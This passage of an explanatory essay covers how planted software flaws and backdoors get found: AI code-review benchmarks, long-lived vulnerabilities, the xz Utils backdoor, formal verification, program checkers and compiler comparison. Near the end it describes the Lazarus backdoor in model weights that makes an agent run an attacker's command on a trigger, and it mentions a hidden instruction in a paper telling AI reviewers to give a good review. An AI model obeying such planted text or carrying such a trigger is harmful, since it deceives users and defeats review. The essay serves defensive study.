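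The table also shows how much a result depends on the way people run a model. GPT-5.2-Codex found only 9% of the backdoors at its standard setting. But more effort doesn't guarantee a good result, since the later GPT-5.4 found only 18% at its highest setting.

The false alarm rate of zero is impressive but uncertain. The benchmark has only 33 tasks, which are split among clean programs, backdoored programs and tests of how well models use the tools. If the model had judged ten clean programs once each, zero false alarms would be compatible with a true rate of up to 26%.

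If one program in ten has a backdoor, as in the earlier Bayes calculation, a clean verdict from Gemini 3.1 Pro lowers the risk from 10% to about 6.4%. If one in a thousand has one, only about one in 350 of the model's alarms is correct. Both figures use Quesma's score as the detection rate, but that score doesn't count cases where a model flags a program with a backdoor and points to the wrong function. Grabowski and colleagues would want a false alarm rate below 0.001% for a practical product, because most software is clean.

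BinaryAudit has other limits as evidence. Quesma wrote the tasks and published the results itself, although it released the tasks so others can repeat the test. Compiled programs are harder to understand than source code, so a model could do much better on code that an AI agent has just written. But the planted backdoors were simple, and a model that misses those would probably miss a larger share of well-disguised ones.

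### Critics that invent problems

In 2024, OpenAI tested AI reviewers on inserted bugs. It paid contractors to put subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug as if they had found it during a review. OpenAI used these examples to train CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that criticises code. The test was close to the one Leike had proposed for AI critics, since the researchers knew where the inserted bugs were.

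CriticGPT caught more bugs than the human contractors whom OpenAI paid to review code. For mistakes that ChatGPT had made by itself, evaluators preferred CriticGPT's criticism to a human reviewer's 63% of the time. But CriticGPT also invented problems more often than people did. The researchers could adjust how thorough it was, but when it caught more bugs, it also invented more problems. People who worked with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as the model did alone and reported fewer invented ones.

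These results were encouraging for ordinary code review. They are weaker evidence about planted flaws, because the contractors were not trying to harm anyone and had little reason to spend days disguising a flaw. The models involved are also long out of date.

AI review has since become an ordinary part of software development. At Anthropic, for example, a Claude reviewer reads proposed changes. Newer models also find serious flaws that people had missed for decades in widely used software. In April 2026, Anthropic gave only about 50 organisations access to one of these models, Claude Mythos Preview, because it considered the model too dangerous for general release.

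In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and David Lie pointed out that Anthropic had not said how often Mythos flagged sound code. Anthropic did report that security contractors agreed with the model's severity ratings in 89% of 198 cases, but this figure covers only reports that reached the contractors, so it doesn't measure how many false alarms the model raised before that. Schneier and Lie wrote that if the model produces thousands of false alarms, it still needs skilled people to sort them out. Without the false alarm rate, nobody outside the company can tell whether the published successes are typical.

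Schneier and Lie also mention independent research in which some similar models detected nearly every real bug but reported plausible vulnerabilities in code that programmers had already repaired. The essay gives no figures, so it is unclear how often this happens or whether it is true of Mythos.

Repaired code is an especially good test of a reviewer because it is nearly identical to the flawed version. In the Vyper example, the two versions differ only in the order of two steps. A reviewer might flag both because code that changes the length of a list often has such flaws. Its detection rate on this flaw would be 100%, even though it had not noticed what made the repaired version safe.

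False alarms already cause trouble for people who maintain software, because someone has to read each report, even if it took no effort to write. According to Grabowski and colleagues, the project behind curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, stopped paying for bug reports partly because so many AI-generated reports were nonsense.

An AI system can remove many of its own false alarms by trying to exploit each flaw it suspects. If the attack works, the flaw is real, as Christiano argued in his dispute with Wentworth. Mythos, for instance, produced 181 usable attacks on the Firefox browser. Testing flaws this way makes a high false alarm rate much less of a problem for anyone who only wants to find and repair flaws. But it doesn't make the absence of reported flaws better evidence that the code is sound, since the reviewer may leave out a real flaw that it failed to exploit.

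Schneier and Lie expect Mythos to do best on software that resembles its training data, such as browsers and popular open-source projects. They expect it to do worse on medical devices, industrial control systems and regional banking software. Its detection rate on open-source programs may therefore be higher than its rate on a hospital's own software, even if the flaws are of the same type.

Planted backdoors in otherwise working code are also a test case in AI control research, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are working against their users.

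### How far better detection goes

AI reviewers will probably improve, and better reviewers make a planted flaw harder to get past review. A flaw that half of all reviews would catch has an even chance of getting past one review, but if reviews catch 99% of such flaws, the person planting it must disguise it much better or almost certainly fail. Many people who could plant a crude backdoor lack the skill or time for a better one. A failed attempt may also expose them and give the client a reason to examine their earlier work.

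AI review also lets a client check code that people would not have had time to read. A company that can afford human review of only a fifth of its files can have an AI system read all of them, and repeat the review whenever a better model appears. A maker can then no longer count on a flaw staying hidden because nobody reads the file it is in. A later review may find flaws that today's models miss, although an attacker may have used them by then.

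Grabowski and colleagues expect attackers to adjust their software to the AI models that anyone can use, so they expect defenders to need private models.

Even a reviewer with a very high detection rate misses some flaws. If a reviewer caught 99% of hidden flaws and raised false alarms on 1% of sound programs, a clean verdict would lower a 10% risk of a hidden flaw to about 0.1%. That risk is acceptable for most software but may be too high for software that controls every account at a bank.

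The 99% figure would have to come from tests on known flaws. BinaryAudit measures how well models find backdoors that Quesma thought of, and SusVibes contains only flaws that programmers eventually discovered. Researchers can add harder examples, but they cannot include a flaw that everyone has missed. A detection rate is also an average over many programs. Certifying that a particular program has no hidden flaw requires evidence covering all of that program's possible inputs, which a reviewer's good record on other programs doesn't provide.

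## Flaws discovered in software already in use

When millions of people use a program for years and report its failures, they test its functions on a larger scale than any laboratory could. But they mostly give it ordinary inputs, so a flaw that only an unusual input triggers can last as long as the program does. In 2026, AI models found flaws more than 20 years old in some of the most heavily examined software in the world. People have also found deliberately planted flaws in widely used software, including one that an engineer discovered because logins took half a second too long.

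### How long accidental flaws last

In *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022) studied 5,914 publicly recorded vulnerabilities from eleven open-source projects, including the Firefox and Chromium browsers, the Linux kernel (the core of the Linux operating system) and OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the traffic on the web. For most of the vulnerabilities, they used the project's history of changes to estimate when the flaw had entered the code. They checked the method on 1,171 vulnerabilities whose origin other people had already traced. Estimates for single vulnerabilities were often wrong by years, but the errors largely cancelled out, and the average estimate was off by only about four months.

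Vulnerabilities stayed in the code for an average of about four years before programmers fixed them. The average was about two years for Chromium, seven for OpenSSL and almost nine for tcpdump, a tool for examining network traffic.

The lifetimes roughly follow an exponential curve, like radioactive decay. With an average of 1,501 days, about 22% of the remaining vulnerabilities disappear each year, and about 9% last longer than ten years. On such a curve, a flaw's age doesn't help predict when somebody will find it. A vulnerability that has gone unnoticed for four years will last another four on average, the same as a new one.

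The average age of the vulnerabilities repaired in a given year also rose, by about 43 days per year. Alexopoulos and colleagues think the more likely explanation is that programmers add new flaws at least about as fast as they repair old ones, and that the flaws are getting older along with the code. They think it unlikely that programmers now introduce fewer flaws and are working through a stock of old ones, because that should have changed the shape of the curve, which stayed the same.

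Alexopoulos and colleagues also looked for an effect of fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program huge numbers of random inputs and watches for crashes. Open-source projects began to use modern fuzzing tools widely around 2016. If the tools had removed the old memory errors, the average age of the errors being fixed should have jumped and then fallen sharply. They saw neither change in the Linux kernel by 2020.

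The data on these lifetimes leave out any flaw that was still undiscovered when the study ended, however old it was, so the true average is probably longer. Each lifetime also ends when programmers repair the flaw, and an attacker may have known about it long before then.

### Old flaws that AI models found in 2026

The oldest flaw that Anthropic's model Mythos Preview had found by April 2026 was in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) traces the flaw to a feature added in 1998. When one computer sends data to another, the receiver reports which parts have arrived, and OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps. The machine crashes if a single report closes the only gap on the list and opens a new one.

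That can happen because OpenBSD compares two positions by subtracting one from the other, and the result has the wrong sign when they are about two billion apart. A single position in the report can then count as both before the gap and after the end of everything received so far, which would otherwise be impossible. Computers working normally never report such positions, and the code did not check for them. Somebody could have run OpenBSD for 27 years without seeing this crash, while an attacker who knew of the flaw could have caused it remotely and repeatedly.

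Mythos also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which most large video services use to process video. FFmpeg divides each frame into numbered slices and records which slice each part of the picture belongs to, using the number 65,535 for parts that belong to no slice. Real videos have only a handful of slices per frame, so no slice gets that number. But in a frame built with 65,536 slices, one of them does, and FFmpeg writes outside its memory and crashes. Fuzzing tools had tried millions of random files on FFmpeg without finding the flaw, presumably because random files almost never contain so many slices. Carlini and colleagues do not rate the flaw as critical, since it would be hard to turn into anything worse than a crash.

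The mistake behind the FFmpeg flaw dates from 2003, but it became a vulnerability only in 2010, when programmers reorganised the surrounding code. A review in 2009 could therefore have correctly found no vulnerability in code that became vulnerable a year later.

A reputation for passing many checks can also discourage people from checking again. Hindustan Times' *AI Is Finding Bugs That Hackers Can Exploit. Get Ready for Bugmageddon* quotes Niels Provos, who wrote the faulty OpenBSD code as a doctoral student. He said that most hackers would not have looked at code that old because they would have assumed that others had already searched it for bugs. He also wondered when a human had last read it.

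Other code had received plenty of attention. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) concerns a flaw in EDK II, the basis of the software that starts most servers before their operating system loads. Faisal's *Anthropic's AI Found an 18-Year-Old Critical Flaw Hiding in Server Firmware* (2026) reports that the project's programmers had revised the faulty code four times since 2008, security auditors had reviewed it, and fuzzing projects had tested it. Google's AI found the same flaw independently. In January 2026, OpenSSL's programmers fixed twelve vulnerabilities that AI tools from a company called AISLE had found. TechRadar's *One job where AI stepping up isn't such a problem* reports that some of these dated from 1998 and had gone undetected through decades of review and testing.

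Some flaws found in more specialised software may be older. *AI uncovers decades-old vulnerabilities in EPICS software* (The IT Nerd, 2026) quotes a security company's employee as saying that four flaws in a control system for physics laboratories were between 14.5 and 31.5 years old.

People can also know about a flaw for years without knowing how much harm it can do. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws*, the foundation behind PHP, a language that runs a large share of websites, had known since 2024 of a flaw in how PHP handles memory. The foundation had found no way to exploit or fix it. In August 2026, researchers using an OpenAI model worked out how an attacker could use the flaw to take over a server.

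Most of these accounts come from companies that sell AI models or security services, which have reason to choose impressive examples. But there is little doubt that the flaws are real, because the software's maintainers confirmed and fixed many of them.

FFmpeg and OpenSSL were among the eleven projects that Alexopoulos and colleagues studied. The FFmpeg flaw was ten years old in 2020, while the average lifetime they measured for FFmpeg was three years. For the Linux kernel, they measured an average of under five years, but ITPro's *AI discovers another decade-old security flaw* reports that 59 bugs from a Microsoft AI audit of parts of the kernel were more than eight years old on average, and three were over 20. The kernel itself is older now, which may explain part of the difference. Still, a better search seems to uncover flaws that earlier searches were less likely to find, and these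 tend to be older.

A better search can also uncover a great many flaws. In October 2026, OpenAI searched the Linux kernel for flaws that let an ordinary user take full control of a machine. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reports 948 of them from a single run, which cost $1.2 million. All 948 had remained in the kernel through years of use on phones, cloud servers and supercomputers. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026), the AI agents examined only about 7% of the code. The rest can't be assumed to contain flaws at the same rate, because the agents had picked out the parts that ordinary users can reach and that matter most for security. The agents demonstrated each flaw with a working attack, so false alarms are a small concern.

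### Which defects get past code review

Many of these projects require someone to review each change before it enters the code. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (Paul, Turzo and Bosu, 2021) examines what reviewers catch and miss in Chromium OS, Google's open-source operating system. It uses a *case-control study*, a method from medicine that compares the histories of people with and without a disease.

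For the defects that reviewers caught, they searched 404,878 reviews from 2011 to 2019 for comments containing security-related words, then read the promising ones by hand. This produced 516 reviews in which somebody had pointed out a real security defect. For the missed defects, they started with 239 security problems that came to light later and traced them back to 374 changes that reviewers had approved. The two groups differed greatly in the types of defect they contained:

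| Type of defect | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a function known to be dangerous | 53 | 0 |
| Failure to release memory or another resource | 71 | 4 |
| Poor coordination between parts that run at the same time | 109 | 13 |
| Wrong calculation, such as the size of a piece of memory | 65 | 17 |
| Missing or faulty check of what a user enters | 9 | 72 |
| Faulty control over who may do what | 8 | 58 |
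| Use of a resource after its release | 3 | 62 |

Reviewers tended to catch defects recognisable from a few lines and to miss those that required running the program or understanding how distant parts of it fit together. Most reviewers in the experiment by Braz and colleagues overlooked the missing check on the number of days, a type of defect that Chromium OS reviewers also often missed.

Reviewers were more likely to miss a defect when the change affected many directories, and less likely when they had often reviewed the same file before. The odds of catching a defect were about 4.6 times as high when the change was labelled as a bug repair. The number of reviewers made no clear difference. People who had done many reviews overall did worse. Paul and colleagues have no definite explanation for this, but suggest that these reviewers may have been tired or hurried.

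Paul and colleagues used different methods to collect the 516 security defects that Chromium OS reviewers caught and the 374 they missed, so 58% is not a reliable estimate of the proportion that reviewers catch. The missed group also includes only defects that somebody later found. If undiscovered defects are harder to recognise than those, the true contrast between easy and hard types could be even larger.

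These defects were apparently accidental, but someone planting a flaw deliberately could use the results, for instance by leaving out a check whose importance depends on code in another directory.

### The half-second delay in xz Utils

Most versions of Linux include xz Utils, a free set of tools for compressing files. Two releases in early 2024 contained a backdoor. The tools still compressed and unpacked files correctly, so they passed the checks a user would think of. But on some Linux systems, the program that handles remote logins loads part of xz Utils, and there the hidden code let the holder of a secret key run commands with full control of the machine. Nobody without the key could trigger the backdoor, as in the black-box construction of Goldwasser and colleagues.

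Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the database PostgreSQL, found the backdoor by accident. He was measuring the database's speed and needed his computer to be otherwise idle, but he noticed that login attempts with wrong usernames, which should fail almost at once, used a surprising amount of computing time. He measured attempts at about 0.8 seconds, up from about 0.3. He traced the extra work to the compression code and remembered that a memory-checking tool had reported strange errors some weeks earlier. On 29 March 2024, about five weeks after the first of the two releases, he published a warning. By then the backdoor had reached test versions of several Linux systems, but not the stable versions that most servers run.

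Ordinary review had little chance of catching the backdoor because the person who wrote it had become one of the project's maintainers. Someone using the name Jia Tan had contributed useful work for about two years and gained the trust of the original maintainer, who ran the project in his spare time. Most of the harmful code was disguised as test data, which people rarely read. The step that activated it was in the released packages but not in the project's public change history, so a volunteer who read every change in that history would not have seen the complete backdoor.

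Freund found the backdoor only because it was slightly badly made. The second release already contained changes meant to stop the memory errors. If the hidden code had delayed logins by five milliseconds instead of 500, he would probably have had no reason to investigate.

### A mismatch between two copies of Linux

The 2003 attempt on the Linux kernel ended sooner. Wheeler describes how the attacker used a single equals sign in place of a double one, the same trick as in two of the programs from Horn's contest. One line appeared to check whether the user was the administrator but instead made the user the administrator. It took effect only after a request that ordinary programs have no reason to make, so normal use would not have revealed it.

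At the time, the kernel's developers kept the main version of the code in one system and a copy in another, for people who preferred the second system. The attacker broke into the computer that held the copy and changed only the copy. Larry McVoy, whose company ran the main system, noticed that the copy contained a change without the usual link to a record of approval. The main version did not contain the change. These discrepancies raised the alarm before anyone had worked out what it did, and the change never entered the main version.

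A comparison like this works well when the two copies are supposed to be identical. It would have been less conclusive for xz Utils, because released packages often contain automatically generated files that are missing from a project's history.

### What the known cases leave out

The Linux attacker bypassed review, and the maker of the xz backdoor had the authority to approve changes and publish releases, so neither submitted the complete flaw to an independent reviewer. The two cases show that an attacker may find it easier to avoid review than to fool a reviewer, but they provide almost no evidence about how often reviewers would catch a planted flaw submitted as an ordinary change.

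Reading code sometimes exposes a planted flaw. Juniper said it discovered the unauthorised code in its firewall software during an internal code review. By then, customers had been running software with the secret password for about two years.

Known cases set only a minimum for the number of planted flaws. If people had found two backdoors in major open-source projects, the published cases would look the same whether attackers had planted two or 200, though the detection rate would be 100% in the first case and 1% in the second. Published cases are also likely to overrepresent backdoors with noticeable side effects, since those are easier to discover.

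Some planted flaws may even be recorded as accidents. Provos could confirm that he had made the OpenBSD mistake himself, but whoever wrote an old line of code is often hard to reach and may not tell the truth. If somebody found a planted flaw after 15 years and it looked like an honest mistake, they would probably fix it and count it as another old bug.

Researchers can estimate how many accidental flaws remain in software by checking how many of the known ones a new search finds. The security company Forescout tested an AI system this way on ten pieces of networking software used in industrial and medical devices. Help Net Security's *AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices with no vendor left to patch* (2026) reports that the system found 66 new vulnerabilities but only 33 of the 82 known ones used for comparison, or about 40%. If it also found 40% of the unknown vulnerabilities, there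 were about 164 of them, and about 98 remain. The real number is probably higher, because undiscovered flaws tend to be harder to find than known ones, and Forescout had used records of earlier investigations to teach the system what to look for. Nobody can make a similar estimate for planted flaws in real software, because there are too few known cases to test a search on.

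## Methods that make the absence of a flaw checkable

A client who searches a program for hidden flaws can't be sure they have found them all. Four methods give firmer assurance by changing what the client has to check. The client can demand a formal proof, check every answer as it arrives, compare the work with a copy they already trust, or accept only work simple enough to understand completely. Under the right conditions, each method can rule out a class of flaws, including planted ones.

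### Proving that a program meets its specification

In formal verification, the maker delivers a program, a specification written in a mathematical language, and a proof that the program meets the specification on every input. A program called a proof checker goes through the proof line by line and accepts or rejects it. The client only has to run the checker, which is as easy as a functional check. The maker has to find the proof, and the client can refuse a program that comes without one.

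Take a routine that sorts numbers by moving them one at a time from the input into a new list, putting each in its proper place. A proof that the result is always in order goes roughly like this:

1. The new list starts empty, so it is in order.
2. If the new list is in order before a number goes in, it is in order afterwards, because the number goes after all the smaller ones and before all the larger ones.
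3. The new list is therefore in order at the end, however long the input was.

These three steps cover infinitely many lists and rule out a hidden trigger. If the routine returned its input unsorted whenever the list contained the number 7731, the conclusion would be false and no valid proof of it could exist, no matter how rare the trigger was or how well the maker had disguised it.

But the proof establishes only that the program meets its specification, and "the result is in order" covers very little of what sorting requires. The table shows what a wrong program could return for the input 3, 1, 3 under increasingly strict specifications.

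| Specification | Wrong result that satisfies it |
|---|---|
| The result is in order | An empty list |
| It is in order and as long as the input | 1, 1, 1 |
| It is in order and contains the same values as the input | 1, 3 |
| It is in order and contains each value as often as the input does | None |

An honest programmer is unlikely to write a sorting routine that returns an empty list. But suppose the routine sorts a company's unpaid bills, and its maker wants one creditor's bills to disappear. A routine that drops those bills and sorts the rest correctly satisfies the first specification, and the maker can supply a valid proof that it does.

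Even the last specification covers only the result, so a routine that meets it could still email the list to a stranger. If the routine sorts customers by surname, the specification also allows two customers called Kim to appear in either order. A malicious routine could use that order to leak secret information, one bit for each such pair.

### Bugs around verified programs

CompCert is a C compiler whose developers proved that its main steps preserve the meaning of the programs it translates. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested it along with other compilers. They used their tool, Csmith, to generate random C programs, compiled each one with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the results. If one compiler's version gave a different result from the others, that compiler probably had a bug. In three years they reported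 more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested sometimes produced a wrong program without warning.

CompCert had such bugs too, but in places that the proof didn't cover. Six were in the part that first reads the source code. One of these made a program treat −1 as larger than a number that could only be 0 or 1. Two other bugs occurred because the specification of the PowerPC processor omitted a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction, so CompCert could produce an instruction that the processor doesn't have. Another tool caught the mistake before the program ran.

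The middle part of a compiler rearranges a program to make it faster. Yang and colleagues found bugs in this part of every other compiler they tested, but none in CompCert's. After they reported the bugs they had found in CompCert's first part, its main developer extended the proof to cover more of that part. Csmith found no wrong translations in the new version in about six years of processor time.

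This is strong evidence that the proof eliminated the kinds of accidental errors that testing had found everywhere else. Csmith doesn't generate every kind of program, however. For example, it leaves out calculations with decimal fractions. Random tests would also probably miss a planted flaw with a rare trigger. But in the parts that the proof covers, a planted flaw would also have to get past the proof checker.

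Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three verified systems. Each system keeps copies of the same data on several computers so that the service survives if one fails. Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs in the verified code that keeps the computers in agreement, although such code is notoriously hard to write correctly and has many bugs in well-established systems without proofs.

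They did find 16 bugs around the verified code. Eleven were in the layer that connects it to the network and the disk, and most of these could crash or hang a server. In one system, a user could put a second command inside the name of a piece of data, and the server would carry it out, much as in an SQL injection. The proof assumed that messages would reach the verified code intact, but nobody had proved that the connecting layer delivered them that way.

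Three bugs were in the verification tools. The tool that ran the checks for a system called IronFleet reported success if the program that searched for proofs crashed, so it then approved anything, including programs that contained a plainly false claim. The copy of the proof-searching program shipped with IronFleet did crash, because it was packaged with incompatible files. A malicious developer who knew of such a bug could pass the check without a proof.

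The other two bugs were in the specifications. A network sometimes delivers a message twice, so IronFleet's server recognises repeated requests and carries them out only once. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this protection by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. If a bank used the altered program, a customer could pay the same bill twice. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and never meant the specification to include this guarantee. Even so, a client who saw only that the program was verified could easily have assumed it was safe for payments.

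Clients can look for gaps in a specification by breaking a program on purpose and checking whether verification fails. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that does this with random changes. The tool needed an average of 18, 377 or 8,015 attempts, depending on the function it targeted, to disable the protection while the program still passed verification. This method works for required behaviors missing from the specification, because the code that performs them can be removed. It is less useful for missing prohibitions, because deleting code would not reveal, for example, that the specification allows the program to email passwords to a stranger.

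### Proofs written by AI systems

A proof checker tests only whether each step follows, so it treats a proof from an untrustworthy AI system exactly like one from an honest mathematician. Persuasion has no effect on it either, including hidden instructions that an AI reviewer might obey. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes one such instruction, which somebody had hidden in a published paper in tiny letters the same colour as the graph around them.

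Formal verification has remained rare mainly because it takes people much more work than programming. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could do this work by giving them formal specifications and having them write both a program and a proof that it met the specification. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language designed for verification, 44% in a version of Rust, and 27% in Lean, which is popular with mathematicians. The tasks differed between languages, so the rates don't show which language is easiest. On the simpler job of proving existing Dafny programs correct, the success rate had risen from 68% to 96% within a year.

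These are impressive results for models from 2025. But most tasks involved a single function, whereas a payment system has thousands that depend on one another. Some answers also relied on tricks instead of complete proofs. Lean, for instance, has a command called `sorry` that lets a programmer leave a gap in a proof to fill in later. Bursuc and colleagues had to scan the answers for this and other tricks before they counted a success. They also inspected a random sample of specifications by hand and found a handful that trivial programs could satisfy, as with the sorting routine. Some of these weaknesses arose in translation between languages, and others arose because the specification's writers had left something out.

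Mathematics should suit this method even better than software, because a proof doesn't run on anyone's computer and so can't leak a password. In OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (August 2026), every result came with a Lean proof written by the AI model. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts, mostly written by an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from an evaluation of roughly 4,000 problems. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), about 42% of the main results had a Lean version.

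A day later, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. Retraction Watch reports that one contained a sign error and the other two depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 others, some to repair proofs. A step-by-step Lean version of the faulty argument would have failed Lean's check. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) quotes the mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who expects most of the results to be right or repairable but worries about those without a Lean proof, which make up more than half.

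A Lean proof also has to prove the intended statement. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations for flowing fluids can break down. It published a written proof and a Lean version. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) compared the two and found that they don't match. For example, one statement in the written proof is stronger than the one Lean checked. The Lean version therefore doesn't establish that the written argument is correct.

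The mismatch probably doesn't affect the main result. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, who led the comparison, thinks the Lean code contains a solution. OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. Someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can rely on the Lean version, after checking that its opening statement expresses the theorem and that it assumes nothing extra. A mathematician who wants to use an intermediate step from the paper has no such assurance. Software buyers face the same risk if the maker proves one version correct and delivers another.

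### Checking each answer

A Lean proof certifies one theorem, but the model that found it may produce nonsense on the next problem. In 1989, the computer scientists Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan proposed checking ordinary programs one answer at a time too. The user runs a *program checker* each time the program gives an answer, rather than proving that the program is always right. If the answer is wrong, the checker will almost certainly report an error.

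One of their examples concerns diagrams made of dots and lines. Two diagrams, A and B, each have 30 numbered dots, and the client wants to know whether they are really the same diagram with the dots numbered differently. There are about 2.7 × 10^32 ways to renumber 30 dots, far too many to try. If the program answers "yes", the client can ask which dot in A corresponds to which in B and check that the lines match. A "no" is harder to check because it claims that none of the renumberings works. The checker tests it with trick questions:

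1. It secretly tosses a coin to choose A or B.
2. It renumbers the dots of the chosen diagram at random.
3. It asks the program whether the result is the same diagram as A.
4. If A and B really are different, a correct program answers "yes" when the coin chose A and "no" when it chose B.
5. If A and B are the same, the renumbered diagram gives no clue about which of them it came from. Whatever the program answers, it has an even chance of being wrong.

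A false "no" has less than a one in a million chance of passing 20 rounds. This holds even if the maker designed the program to deceive this checker, because the program has no access to the coin flips.

A program checker only has to deal with the inputs that people actually use, so nobody has to cover all possible inputs in advance. An attacker's trigger becomes one of these inputs as soon as the attacker types it, so a maker who knows the trigger gains little from it. If the checker counts the bills before and after sorting, the routine that drops a creditor's bills would fail the check the first time it dropped one.

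The method has worked on some very large problems. Programs that search for solutions to logical constraints now commonly produce a proof when they report no solution. In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used such a program to show that every way of dividing the numbers from 1 to 7,825 into two groups leaves at least one group containing three numbers with *a*² + *b*² = *c*². There are 2^7,825 ways to divide the numbers, and the proof covering all of them took up about 200 terabytes. A separate program checked the proof, so the result doesn't depend on trusting the program that did the search.

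Many programs, however, give answers that nobody can check quickly. To check whether the login routine was right to let Ana in, a checker would have to compare her typed password with the one on record, which is the routine's whole job. A client who had such a checker would not need the routine. The only way to check advice on how to treat an illness or run a company may be to wait and see what happens.

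A correct answer also doesn't show that the program did nothing else. The sorting routine could return a correct list after sending a copy to a competitor. The client can reduce this risk by running the routine on an isolated computer and taking only the list from it. The routine could still leak information through the order in which it lists the two customers called Kim, unless the client specifies how to order customers with the same name.

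When a checker rejects an output, the client is left without an answer, so an attacker could use the flaw's trigger to stop a service at a bad moment. For some tasks, the client can still recover the right answer using the methods of Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, which remove the effect of a flaw without finding it. Otherwise, the client needs a second, slower program as a backup.

### Comparing with a trusted copy

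Reading source code couldn't expose Thompson's altered compiler, because he could delete the alterations from the source. Wheeler developed a method, *diverse double-compiling*, that can expose such an attack. Suppose a client has a compiler, A, and the source code it supposedly came from. The client also needs a second compiler, T, from a different maker.

1. The client compiles A's source code with T. The result, X, contains different machine instructions from A, because T translates in its own way. But X should behave exactly as the source code says.
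2. The client compiles the same source code again, this time with X. Call the result Y.
3. The client compares Y with A, bit by bit.

Since X behaves as its source code specifies, Y contains exactly the instructions the source code requires. If A is clean and was compiled from this source with a clean copy of A, then A and Y are identical. If A contains Thompson's alterations, it has extra instructions that Y lacks.

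The second compiler can have bugs, as long as none of them affects this test. To defeat the test, an attacker would have to alter the second compiler so that it planted the same flaw. A client can make this harder by repeating the test with other compilers, or with one older than the compiler under suspicion. In his 2009 dissertation, Wheeler proved that the method works under these conditions and demonstrated it on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small compiler with a deliberately planted flaw.

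Two compilers seem to rarely make the same mistake. Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong result for one of their test programs, whereas the programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment often failed on the same inputs. But the compiler result is evidence about accidental mistakes, and someone attacking both compilers would make the flaws match on purpose.

A good disguise doesn't help a maker against comparison, because the client looks for any difference at all, however innocent the altered part looks. This is how McVoy caught the attempt on the Linux kernel before anyone understood what the extra lines did. But Wheeler's method shows only that a compiler matches its source code. If the source code contains a backdoor that readers have overlooked, the compiler will contain it too and still pass the check.

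The same approach works for the weights of AI models. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* describes an attack called Lazarus that alters fewer than ten of the neurons in a model's network. The attacker picks neurons that the model rarely uses and changes their weights so that they react to a trigger, such as a certain date. When the trigger appears, the model outputs the attacker's command, and an AI agent running on the model may carry it out. Until then, the model behaves normally in standard safety tests.

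Microsoft's researchers found that advanced AI agents could spot these unusual weights when asked to look for them, but the researchers say that reliable detection requires comparing the weights with the originals. This is easy when the model is supposed to be an exact copy, because a single changed number shows that somebody has tampered with it. If a company has trained the model further on its own data, many weights will differ for innocent reasons. Microsoft advises looking for large changes concentrated in a few places, since ordinary training spreads its changes widely. This method is less certain than checking an exact copy, because an attacker who knew about it could try to spread the changes too.

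Without the originals, the client has to go back to searching. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner for backdoors that an attacker creates by training a model on doctored examples. According to The Hacker News, the scanner relies on the fact that such models tend to memorise those examples. It gets the model to reproduce memorised text, picks out suspicious phrases, and ranks them by how strongly they change the model's internal behaviour. It works best on backdoors that always produce the same output, and Microsoft doesn't claim that it finds every kind. It might well miss Lazarus, which involves no training and so gives the model no doctored examples to memorise.

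Comparison can't help with wholly new work, because there is no clean copy to compare it with. This is the case when a client orders a payment system that nobody has written before, or when a developer plants a backdoor in a new AI model during training. The model's original weights contain the backdoor, so a customer's copy that matches them contains it too.

The client could order a second version from another maker, but two honest programmers would write different code, so comparing the text would prove nothing. The client would have to run both versions and compare their answers. Doing this only during testing would probably miss a rare trigger. The client could instead do it every time somebody uses the system, so that the second version checks each answer. This can catch a backdoor that only one version has, but it costs twice as much and still doesn't cover side effects.

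Once the client trusts a version, later changes are easier to check. A computer can list the differences, so an engineer can review 50 new lines instead of 50,000. The new lines may still hide a flaw, and their effect may depend on code elsewhere, as in Chromium OS.

### Accepting only simple work

Clients can also make checking easier by limiting what they accept. Christiano would send back any program he couldn't follow, and a client can turn this into fixed rules about a program's length, language and permitted commands. The maker then has fewer places to hide a flaw, and the client may be able to reason about everything the program could do.

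Linux uses such rules for small programs that users load into its kernel, for instance to filter network traffic. A mistake in one could crash the machine or expose all its data. The eBPF verifier therefore checks each program before it runs and rejects it unless the check shows that the program will finish and will use only memory it is allowed to use. For years, the verifier rejected every program that contained a loop. Rice's theorem allows this kind of cautious checker, and programmers regularly have to rewrite safe programs because the verifier can't show that they are safe. The verifier has also had bugs. In 2020, the security researcher Manfred Paul found an error in how it calculated the range of possible values of a number, and used the error to take full control of a machine.

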